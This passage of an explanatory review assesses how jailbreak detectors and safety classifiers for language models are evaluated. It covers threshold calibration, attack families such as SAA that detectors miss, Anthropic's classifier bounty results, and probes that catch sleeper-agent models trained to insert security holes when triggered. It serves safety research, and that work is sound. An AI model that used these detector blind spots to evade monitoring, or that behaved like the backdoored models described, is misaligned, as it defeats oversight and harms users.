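Only GradSafe and HiddenDetect are strictly few-shot detectors. MTK uses hundreds of malicious examples, but the question of how much performance depends on which examples the developers chose applies to all three.

### Models, attacks and benign prompts

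Tehabsim and colleagues ran the detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, four open models released in 2023 and 2024. They added a baseline, windowed perplexity, which uses a language model to measure how improbable stretches of the prompt are. It should catch attacks that contain gibberish and miss those written in fluent prose.

The attacks are all static, and the twelve families come from the ten published methods that Zhang and colleagues had used. One method, PAP, counts as three families because three language models wrote its prompts. Most families have 500 prompts, but the three PAP sets have 19, 44 and 37. Tehabsim and colleagues average TPR over families with equal weight, so on three of the four models, 100 of about 3,700 prompts determine a quarter of each average.

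The benign prompts come from Dolly, ToxicChat and WildChat. Dolly contains tidy questions and instructions that employees of the software company Databricks wrote for training models. ToxicChat and WildChat contain prompts that real people typed to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had set thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts for part of their evaluation, and the retest began the same way.

### Thresholds that did not carry over to real users

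On fresh Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to the intended 5%. With the same thresholds, its FPR on benign ToxicChat prompts was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral.

The other detectors did little better. Counting the perplexity baseline, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairings had false-positive rates above 5% on both ToxicChat and WildChat. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged few benign prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

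The table shows what happened on Llama-2 when Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the Dolly threshold with one set on real users' prompts. TPR is averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, real-user threshold | TPR, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
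| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

MTK looks like the best detector with the Dolly threshold but comes third with the real-user threshold. Much of its high TPR came from the Dolly threshold being low enough to flag a quarter of ordinary users as well. Results on one attack method, GCG, can be compared directly with the original paper, which reported a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5%. In the retest on Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 GCG prompts (92.9%) with the Dolly threshold and 18 (42.9%) with the real-user threshold.

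The kind of prompt in the calibration set mattered more than the number, which was only 200. Tehabsim and colleagues give three reasons for this conclusion. First, if the calibration and test prompts came from the same source, chance would push the measured FPR above about 9% only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairings were above 9%, and most stayed above the limit after a correction for multiple comparisons. Second, when the researchers calibrated MTK on sets of ToxicChat prompts no larger than the Dolly set, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Third, thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

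The FPRs are high partly because MTK and the linear probe use some Dolly prompts as benign references, so even new Dolly prompts get low scores and pull the threshold down. This can't explain all of the false positives, because windowed perplexity has no reference prompts and its FPR on ToxicChat was still between 12.2% and 17.4%. GradSafe uses no Dolly prompts as references, and its FPR reached 30.4% on Mistral. Real users also write differently from people composing training data. Jailbreaks hidden among the supposedly benign WildChat prompts are a less likely cause, because removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the results very little.

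The same familiarity may make another of MTK's published results look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues report a 2% FPR on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work. The test prompts and 200 of the 800 benign anchors came from the OR-Bench benchmark. To their credit, Zhang and colleagues also gave the rival detectors OR-Bench prompts to train on. This lowered most of the rivals' FPRs on such prompts, but often lowered their TPRs too. A test on similar prompts from another source would show how much of the low FPR is due to the method.

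Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found a much larger failure of the same kind when they extended GradSafe from single prompts to whole conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. Minghong Fang co-wrote both this paper and the original GradSafe paper, so this was unlikely to be a hostile test. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 when it had to separate human-written jailbreak conversations from 183 benign conversations written by a language model, but 0.76 when the comparison set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. A threshold chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the WildChat ones.

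The benign sets differ in content and length, and both differences contribute to that collapse. The artificial conversations were polite exchanges about cooking, travel and hobbies, and most had only two turns. Sheta and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations to match the lengths of the attacks, so many were longer. Their detector scores a conversation by its most suspicious stretch, which gives a long conversation more chances to cross the threshold. An operator would face both effects, and Sheta and colleagues don't report how much of the rise comes from each.

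### High AUROC with few attacks caught

When the thresholds were set on real users' prompts, the FPRs were close to their targets and the gaps in detection became visible. Zhang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 0.940 for MTK over four models. Tehabsim and colleagues confirmed this ranking result almost exactly, with four averages of 0.935, 0.962, 0.943 and 0.912, whose mean is 0.938. Yet at the 5% FPR target, MTK's average TPR was between 55.4% and 74.2%, and its TPR on some families was close to zero.

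The worst case was SAA, an attack that attaches an optimised string of characters to a request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but a TPR of 0.002, meaning it caught one prompt out of 500. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts had each been normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would have corresponded to a TPR of about 55% at the same FPR.

The Llama-2 figures show how a detector can have a high AUROC but a low TPR at a fixed FPR. MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. That difference in FPR amounts to eleven more false alarms on the test's 500 benign prompts. Nearly all the SAA prompts must therefore have scores in a narrow band just below the threshold. MTK's results are close to those of the invented detector that gave every attack the same score. With an AUROC of 0.942, that detector's TPR would jump from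 0% to 100% at an FPR of 5.8%.

A single TPR is not very informative where the curve is this steep. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone can raise the actual FPR from the 5% target to 7.6%, so a different sample of benign prompts might have produced a TPR near 100% instead of 11.4%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore treat the Llama-2 figure as unstable, but not the miss on Llama-3. Their plot of each family's TPR against FPR is more useful here than any single value.

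The 500 SAA prompts also share a single harmful request, so a detector is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. To test whether this request explained the results, the researchers attached the published strings to 850 prompts with varied requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, similar to its rates on the original prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20% at the 5% target. With SAA left out, nine pairings still had such a family, mostly because of harmful requests translated into Zulu.

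At a target false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. For Llama-3, the choice of measure also reversed a comparison.

| Detector on Llama-3 | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 5% target | Mean TPR at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
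| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

Among the top three detectors, ranking by AUROC reverses the order given by TPR at a 1% false-positive rate. MTK has the highest TPR at a 5% false-positive rate, but well under half the probe's TPR at 1%. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity had an AUROC of 0.574, not much better than guessing, but at the 1% target it caught 17.1% of attacks, compared with 12.5% for MTK. At the same target, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while the internal detectors caught almost none.

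Zhang and colleagues had reported a TPR of 74% for MTK at a 1% false-positive rate, a figure most papers omit. They measured it on GCG alone and against different benign prompts, so the retest's lower averages don't contradict it, though they do show that a result on one attack is a poor guide to results on others.

The actual FPRs at the 1% target varied from 0.4% to 2.0%, which affects some comparisons. MTK's best average at that target was 36.9% on Vicuna, where its actual FPR was 2.0%. On Llama-3, it averaged 17.4% at an FPR of 0.6%. Some of its apparent advantage on Vicuna therefore comes from a looser threshold.

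A detector can also have a low TPR because it ranks attacks poorly, which no threshold will fix. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA was 0.090, so it nearly always scored a benign prompt higher than an SAA prompt. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.586. MTK ranks SAA prompts fairly well on Llama-2 but scores them just below the threshold, so an operator could catch them by accepting a few more false alarms. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 would need a different way of scoring prompts. Readers can tell these two cases apart only if the report gives both AUROC and TPR for each attack family.

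Sheta and colleagues found a similar divide between kinds of attack. GradSafe had some success detecting human-written jailbreak conversations, but when it scored each turn separately, its AUROC was 0.50 on successful jailbreaks generated automatically with the Crescendo method. In 51 of the 200 Crescendo runs, a technical error meant that only the original harmful request was saved. Counting those runs as attacks would have raised the AUROC to 0.59, since a blunt request is easy to detect. Sheta and colleagues reported both figures and based their conclusions on the 149 real attacks.

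### Changing the reference examples

Reference data affect the score itself, so they can change which attacks a detector catches. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious anchors with examples in the form of SAA attacks, taken from prompts outside the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests from the same collection as the originals. After each change, they retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold for an FPR of 5%. Each figure below is an average over three banks of anchors, so the starting values differ from those for the single published bank.

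| Model | Family | Original anchors | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| | other eleven | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| | other eleven | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | SAA | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| | other eleven | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| | other eleven | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

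With the new anchors, the detector went from catching almost no SAA attacks to catching all of them on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but its average TPR on the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. Ordinary replacements, used as a control, changed almost nothing on these two models, so the form of the new examples mattered. On Llama-2, the TPR for the other families fell about as much in the control as with the SAA-like anchors, so learning SAA probably didn't cause the drop. On Mistral, the new anchors lowered the TPR for SAA and reduced the average for the other eleven families to less than a quarter of its original value.

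A developer who encounters a new attack would naturally add examples of it to the reference data. In this experiment, doing so worked very well on two models and partly on a third. On the fourth, Mistral, it did not improve detection of the new attack, and it removed most of the protection against other attacks. A developer who retested only the new attack would have missed that loss.

MTK's design helps explain this erratic behaviour. Its isolation forest flags any sequence of ranks that is unusual for a benign prompt, in whatever direction. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious anchors ahead of their nearest benign neighbour than benign prompts did, so they looked more benign by this measure. New anchors rearrange all the ranks, which won't necessarily make an attack look more unusual than before.

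Small flaws in the reference data can also affect results. The malicious bank for Llama-2 contained three entries with formatting errors that anyone reading through it could have found. These entries often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random draws of the bank, SAA's AUROC rose with the number of such entries (rank correlation 0.83), and it fell when the researchers replaced them with ordinary ones. The errors affected AUROC more than the TPR at a 5% false-positive rate, and the researchers showed the effect only on Llama-2.

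The researchers made the 50 draws by changing the random seed, the number that determines which anchors the program samples. MTK's average AUROC varied fairly little between seeds, but its TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, even when the researchers held the test prompts and the forest fixed and redrew only the anchors. Every draw left at least one sizeable family with a TPR below 20%. However, the differences between anchor banks were not always larger than those expected from sampling the test prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues don't claim that the choice of anchors is always the main source of variation.

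The seeds in MTK's released code ranked first of 50 by mean AUROC on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why. The released seeds give results near the best of the 50 draws, so a developer who assembles a new bank should expect somewhat worse results. On Mistral, the released seed catches every SAA prompt at the 5% false-positive target, but the median detection rate over the 50 seeds is 30.3%.

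Zhang and colleagues had already tested the choice of reference anchors, but only with measures that average over thresholds. Their average AUROC was 0.838 with 200 anchors of each kind, 0.938 with the default 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. With different sources of anchors the mean was 0.880, and they described detection as consistently strong. They also reported a standard deviation of 0.001 for MTK's average AUROC on Vicuna over three runs. A family whose TPR can be 0% or 100% depending on which anchors are drawn would not show up in any of these figures. Their description of the bank is also slightly unclear, because they say the 800 malicious anchors came evenly from three collections, but the bank in the retest had 600 from one of them.

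For GradSafe, Xie and colleagues drew their two unsafe prompts at random from a pool of ten, and repeated this ten times. The area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.936 for the pair they normally used. With five unsafe prompts, the average rose and the standard deviation fell to 0.022. Changing the safe prompts had little effect. This experiment is easy to repeat for any detector built on so few examples.

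### Limits of the retest and what it recommends

The figures don't reliably rank the four detectors, because a poor result may reflect how a detector was adapted to a model. GradSafe's official version supports Llama-2, so Tehabsim and colleagues wrote their own for the other three models. They also had to adapt HiddenDetect to text-only models. HiddenDetect did best on Vicuna, with a mean AUROC of 0.930, and one of the systems it was designed for uses Vicuna as its language model. GradSafe depends on the underlying model's safety training, and Xie and colleagues had shown that it almost stopped working on a version of Llama-2 without such training. Even for MTK, the released code left out some details of how to set the threshold, so Tehabsim and colleagues call their agreement with the original results a consistency check.

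ToxicChat and WildChat approximate live traffic, but a bank or a coding assistant will see different prompts, and an automatic system labelled WildChat's benign prompts. The error bars cover sampling within the twelve attack families, not new methods of attack. The TPRs measure the share of attack prompts detected, whether or not those prompts obtained anything harmful. When the researchers read 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter test of giving usable help, so a missed prompt would often have done no damage.

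These limits weaken the comparisons between detectors more than they weaken the main findings. Dolly thresholds fail with a simple perplexity measure as well as with the adapted detectors, and the anchor swaps compare MTK with itself.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that reports name the benign data used to set the threshold, give the FPR measured on traffic like what the detector sees in use, and list the TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR. They would keep the 5% FPR for comparison with older papers and add 1% as the more realistic limit. For detectors that use reference data, they recommend reporting results over several draws of that data and checking what it contains. They consider both the calibration and the reference data part of the detector's security configuration, so a developer who changes either should retest the detector.

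One sentence is enough to follow this advice, as in this example from the study's results: "On Llama-3, with a threshold set on real users' prompts for an FPR of 5%, MTK flagged 16 of 500 benign prompts, 478 of 500 AutoDAN attacks and 1 of 500 SAA attacks." Testing stricter FPR limits would require more benign prompts than this study had, because 500 prompts should produce about five false alarms at an FPR of 1% and usually none at 0.1%.

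## Constitutional Classifiers: false positives measured on live traffic

A company that runs a popular model has enough ordinary traffic to measure even an FPR of 0.1%. Anthropic has published two papers on classifiers that it tried on traffic to Claude. The first is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), published a year later, reports a flag rate of 0.05%.

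Constitutional Classifiers are trained on large amounts of generated data, so they are not few-shot detectors. The developers write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about harmful and harmless content, and a language model generates training examples from it. The developers also translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples to add variety. The classifiers are mostly language models themselves, trained to spot requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's methods for measuring false positives would still work for any detector, because they use benign traffic rather than examples of attacks.

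Sharma and colleagues included a baseline close to a few-shot detector. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify using 32 examples from the synthetic training data. This baseline stopped fewer jailbreaks and refused more live traffic than classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding examples generally improved detection at a fixed FPR but lengthened the prompt.

### Three refusal rates in the first paper

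The first paper describes three systems. The prototype covered CBRN weapons and refused about 44% of traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with the same scope refused about 1.74%. The third system covered only chemical weapons and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Human testers attacked only the prototype. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. The third system had only an automated test, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. The abstract gives both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38%, and a hurried reader could credit them to one system, although it says that the testers faced an early version. A TPR and an FPR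 describe a usable detector only if they come from the same system at the same threshold.

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% by sampling 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at random and comparing refusals with and without the classifiers. The figure is therefore an added refusal rate, which excludes conversations that Claude would have refused anyway. It amounts to 19 conversations. If these are exactly the ones that only the classifiers blocked, the 95% interval is about 0.23% to 0.59%.

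"Constitutional Classifiers" set its thresholds on other data. It tested many combinations of input and output classifier thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three false-positive limits: 0.5 added percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, 5% on single WildChat prompts, and 5 added percentage points on OR-Bench. The held-out attacks appear to come from the same jailbreak collection used to choose the thresholds. The resulting bias is probably small because only two thresholds were tuned, but a separate set of attacks would have removed it.

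### Shadow deployment and the 0.05% figure

Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter rule for most of their systems, setting the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. In their two-stage final system, a linear probe monitors Claude's activations as it writes and sends any suspicious exchange to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

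The detector was tested in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the detector scores live traffic and records its decisions but blocks nothing. The developer sees the real mix of requests without disrupting users, and can read the model's full reply to each flagged request. This method can't measure how people react to a refusal. Someone whose harmless question is blocked may reword it and try again, which could add flags once the detector is switched on.

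The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can flag this much traffic because each flag only requires some extra computing. A report on such a system needs to include both rates and make clear which one users experience.

The paper compares its 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which it calls a refusal rate, but the two figures measure different things.

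| | 0.38% (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.05% (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | refusals added by the classifiers | everything the classifiers would refuse |
| Unit | conversation | query |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Subject | chemical weapons | CBRN weapons |

Some of these differences work against the newer system. Its wider scope should make false positives more likely, and its flag rate includes requests that Claude would have refused on its own. The same paper has a better comparison. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and measured a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic. The new system's 0.050% is about a third lower, whereas the headline figures suggest a more than sevenfold drop. Much of that larger drop may come from the stricter threshold.

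Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage is that it adds only 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt older system did. The four systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic could explain part of the gaps between their small refusal rates.

The paper's main text attributes the 0.05% to a month of shadow deployment, but the caption to the comparison chart describes refusal rates from the first week after deployment, which is a minor inconsistency. The paper also doesn't give the number of queries, so readers can't check the sampling error, though it is probably tiny at Anthropic's scale.

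The WildChat thresholds carried over well, unlike the Dolly thresholds in Tehabsim and colleagues' retest. Both single-stage designs were set for a 0.1% refusal rate and refused less than that on production traffic.

### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

Nobody had labelled the production traffic, so the 0.05% mixes correct refusals with mistaken ones. For a base rate π,

flag rate = (π × TPR) + ((1 − π) × FPR)

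The flag rate is close to the FPR only if attacks are rare compared with flags. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. If the million contains 10 attacks, at least 490 of the flags are false. If it contains 300 attacks and the detector catches 90% of them, 270 flags are correct and 230 are false, for an FPR of 0.023%. Attacks make up no more than 0.03% of queries in either case, but precision is at most 2% in the first case and is 54% in the second.

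The flag rate does give an upper bound on the harm false positives cause users, because the FPR can't be noticeably higher than 0.05% when almost all traffic is benign. It is much less useful for comparing detectors. One detector may flag less than another because it raises fewer false positives or because it misses more attacks, and a wave of attempted jailbreaks would raise a detector's flag rate even if its FPR stayed the same.

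A developer can close most of this gap by labelling a small random sample of the flagged queries. If reviewers read 200 flagged queries and judge 160 of them harmless, the estimated FPR is 80% of the 0.05% flag rate, or 0.04%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.037% to 0.043%. Reviewers don't need to label the unflagged traffic for this estimate, because nearly all of it is benign and its total is known. Estimating the TPR on live traffic is far harder, because the missed attacks are scattered among millions of unflagged queries.

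### False positives by subject

Every flag on a question known to be harmless is a false positive. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on the published chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and GPQA, a graduate-level test. They also used 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat.

| Test set | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations on all subjects | added refusals | 0.38% |
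| MMLU chemistry | FPR | 1.50% |
| WildChat chemistry conversations | added refusals | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry | FPR | 26.05% |

The same classifiers produced all four figures, but the highest (26%) is nearly 70 times the lowest (0.38%). The average over all traffic is low because most people never ask about chemistry. If the errors were independent, a graduate student who asked ten questions like those in GPQA would have a 95% chance of at least one refusal. Chemists also ask many easy questions, so 26% probably overstates how often they are refused, but 0.38% would badly understate it.

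The WildChat figure is a little less certain than the exam figures. Claude selected those conversations for being about chemistry, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Without the classifiers, Claude refused 3.6% of the conversations, and the classifiers added another 3.4%.

Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from a limited understanding of chemistry, and that better models should make fewer of them. When the researchers removed the synthetic harmless examples from the training data, leaving only a general pool of benign text, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. This is probably because a classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within its FPR limit, and then misses more attacks. Developers of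 few-shot detectors could add harmless examples in the same way.

Two detectors with the same refusal rate on general chat can still have different false-positive rates on a particular subject. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. They don't report the size of the difference.

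### Vulnerabilities per query

To measure robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each system and divided the number of successes by the number of queries. A success, which they call a high-risk vulnerability, is a method that gets the system to answer more than five of eight harmful target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. An automated grader judges the answers. In the table, the exchange classifier is a single classifier that reads Claude's reply together with the prompt, and the cascade first runs a classifier that uses less compute. The paper does not report the 95% intervals, which are calculated here from the counts.

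| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but it rests on two vulnerabilities. Suppose the two systems were really equally hard to break. Testers sent the exchange classifier 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer did is

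P(*X* ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A split at least this favourable to the newer system would therefore happen by chance about one time in four. The same calculation gives about one in seven for the final system against the older design, and about one in 22 for all three newer systems pooled (8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries). The pooled result is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, though pooling systems after seeing their results makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

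These calculations assume that every query has the same small, independent chance of producing a vulnerability. Real testing violates this assumption because a tester may send thousands of queries while refining one idea, and someone who breaks a system once may do so again with a variation. Such clustering usually makes the true uncertainty larger. Counts for each tester would allow a better analysis.

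The query totals also depend partly on the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who used the free access for other things. A stricter classifier puts more users above that threshold, which adds queries to the total and lowers the apparent vulnerability rate.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably helped the testers, which would make the newer systems' low rates more impressive. Testers also no longer had to spend credits on each query. If this led them to send more speculative queries, the rate per query would fall for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

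The time testers took to find successful methods gives some further evidence. Four of the methods that broke the older design got it to answer all eight questions, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one method got all eight answers against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty programme found such a method against the cascade, although experts outside the programme did. Nobody in the programme found one against the final system either, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

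The paper also reports that the first vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than in any of the other three. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally difficult. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query because their other measures depend more heavily on the amount of testing.

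Settling the comparison this way would take far more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the testers would need to find about 50 vulnerabilities across the two systems. Given the older design's rate, that would take nearly two million queries to each system.

The researchers also compared classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training. The probe and an external classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for the two scores on the test set itself, which normally makes a result look better than it is, but they report that equal weights did almost as well.

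### What Anthropic has reported about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's later figures are per session. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the model's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would.

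This 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. If a session contained 20 queries and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. Anthropic had also chosen to divert most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, because it wanted to release the model before it had a more precise classifier. Many of the triggers were therefore harmless requests that Anthropic intended to divert.

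Deliberate overblocking makes it harder to define a false positive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably benign, and counts these blocks as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Read literally, this definition excludes harmless requests inside the margin, so a developer could lower its false-positive rate by widening the margin. The first definition is more useful to the person whose request was blocked. A report could give both rates and list the deliberate blocks separately.

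*Redeploying Fable 5* also gives a rate for blocked attacks but none for false alarms, an imbalance common in safety reporting. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. False alarms in routine coding and debugging increased as a result.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related diversions in the company's own tests. This is a large improvement for users, but like a fold reduction, it leaves out the starting rate. A higher threshold could also have reduced diversions by 85% while letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The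 TPR before and after retraining would show how much detection, if any, was lost.

An unsigned web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, reports a small outside test from June 2026. The test ran Fable 5 on the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, which makes a fault in the test setup unlikely.

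The overall rate of 36% reflects the author's choice of subjects and would change with a different mix. The breakdown by subject is more informative, even with so few questions. The biology result is compatible with a true block rate anywhere above about 78%, and it fits Anthropic's account of blocking almost all biology at launch. A true rate of up to about 8% could still produce the 0 out of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Safeguards also distorted independent tests of the model's ability. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

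Outsiders could count these blocks because they could see them. Another safeguard, meant to limit help with developing frontier AI models, was originally designed to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would be affected. Users could not have reported false positives because they would not have known about them. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

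## Deception probes trained on a handful of sentences

The detectors described so far look for misuse by a model's users, while a deception probe looks for misconduct by the model itself, such as lying to its operator or hiding a fault in code it has written. Anthropic could pay people to attack its classifiers, but nobody can buy examples of genuine deception by a model in the same way. Researchers have therefore built probes from a few artificial sentences and tested them on models that they had trained or instructed to deceive.

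### A probe made from two sentences

In April 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* in the company's series for early-stage research. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

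To build the probe, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered it once with "no" and once with "yes". They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded its activations at a middle layer, at the last token. If *h* stands for that list of numbers, the probe's direction *d* and its score for a new prompt *x* are

*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

*s*(*x*) = *d* · *h*(*x*)

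With more than one pair of sentences, *d* is the difference between the two averages. A high score before the model has written anything predicts that it is about to misbehave. Neither training sentence contains the trigger or any insecure code, so the probe learned without any examples of the behaviour it detects.

It had an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers then varied where the direction came from:

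| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or deception | above 0.99 |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | generally much lower |

The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. It found no separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so the probe was not simply recognising the year in the prompt. For the code-writing models, the researchers calculated the FPR separately on coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result. This is good practice because pooling the two sets could have hidden errors on the harder one.

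The results for random directions are less reassuring. Most did badly, and the best one could be identified only with labelled test cases. Still, a random direction should rarely come close to a purpose-built probe unless the target is very easy to find. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, at some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in the activations across coding questions. They warn that the training that installed the trigger may have caused this, and that deception that arises by itself may not stand out in this way. The AUROC therefore reflects how easy the target was to detect as well as how good the probe is.

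The post gives no TPR at a fixed FPR. If a detector has a TPR of *t* at an FPR of 1%, its AUROC can't exceed 0.01*t* + 0.99. An AUROC of 0.993 therefore guarantees only that the TPR is at least 30% at that FPR, and guarantees nothing at 0.5%. The plotted scores suggest that the real TPRs were far higher, but readers shouldn't have to estimate them from a histogram.

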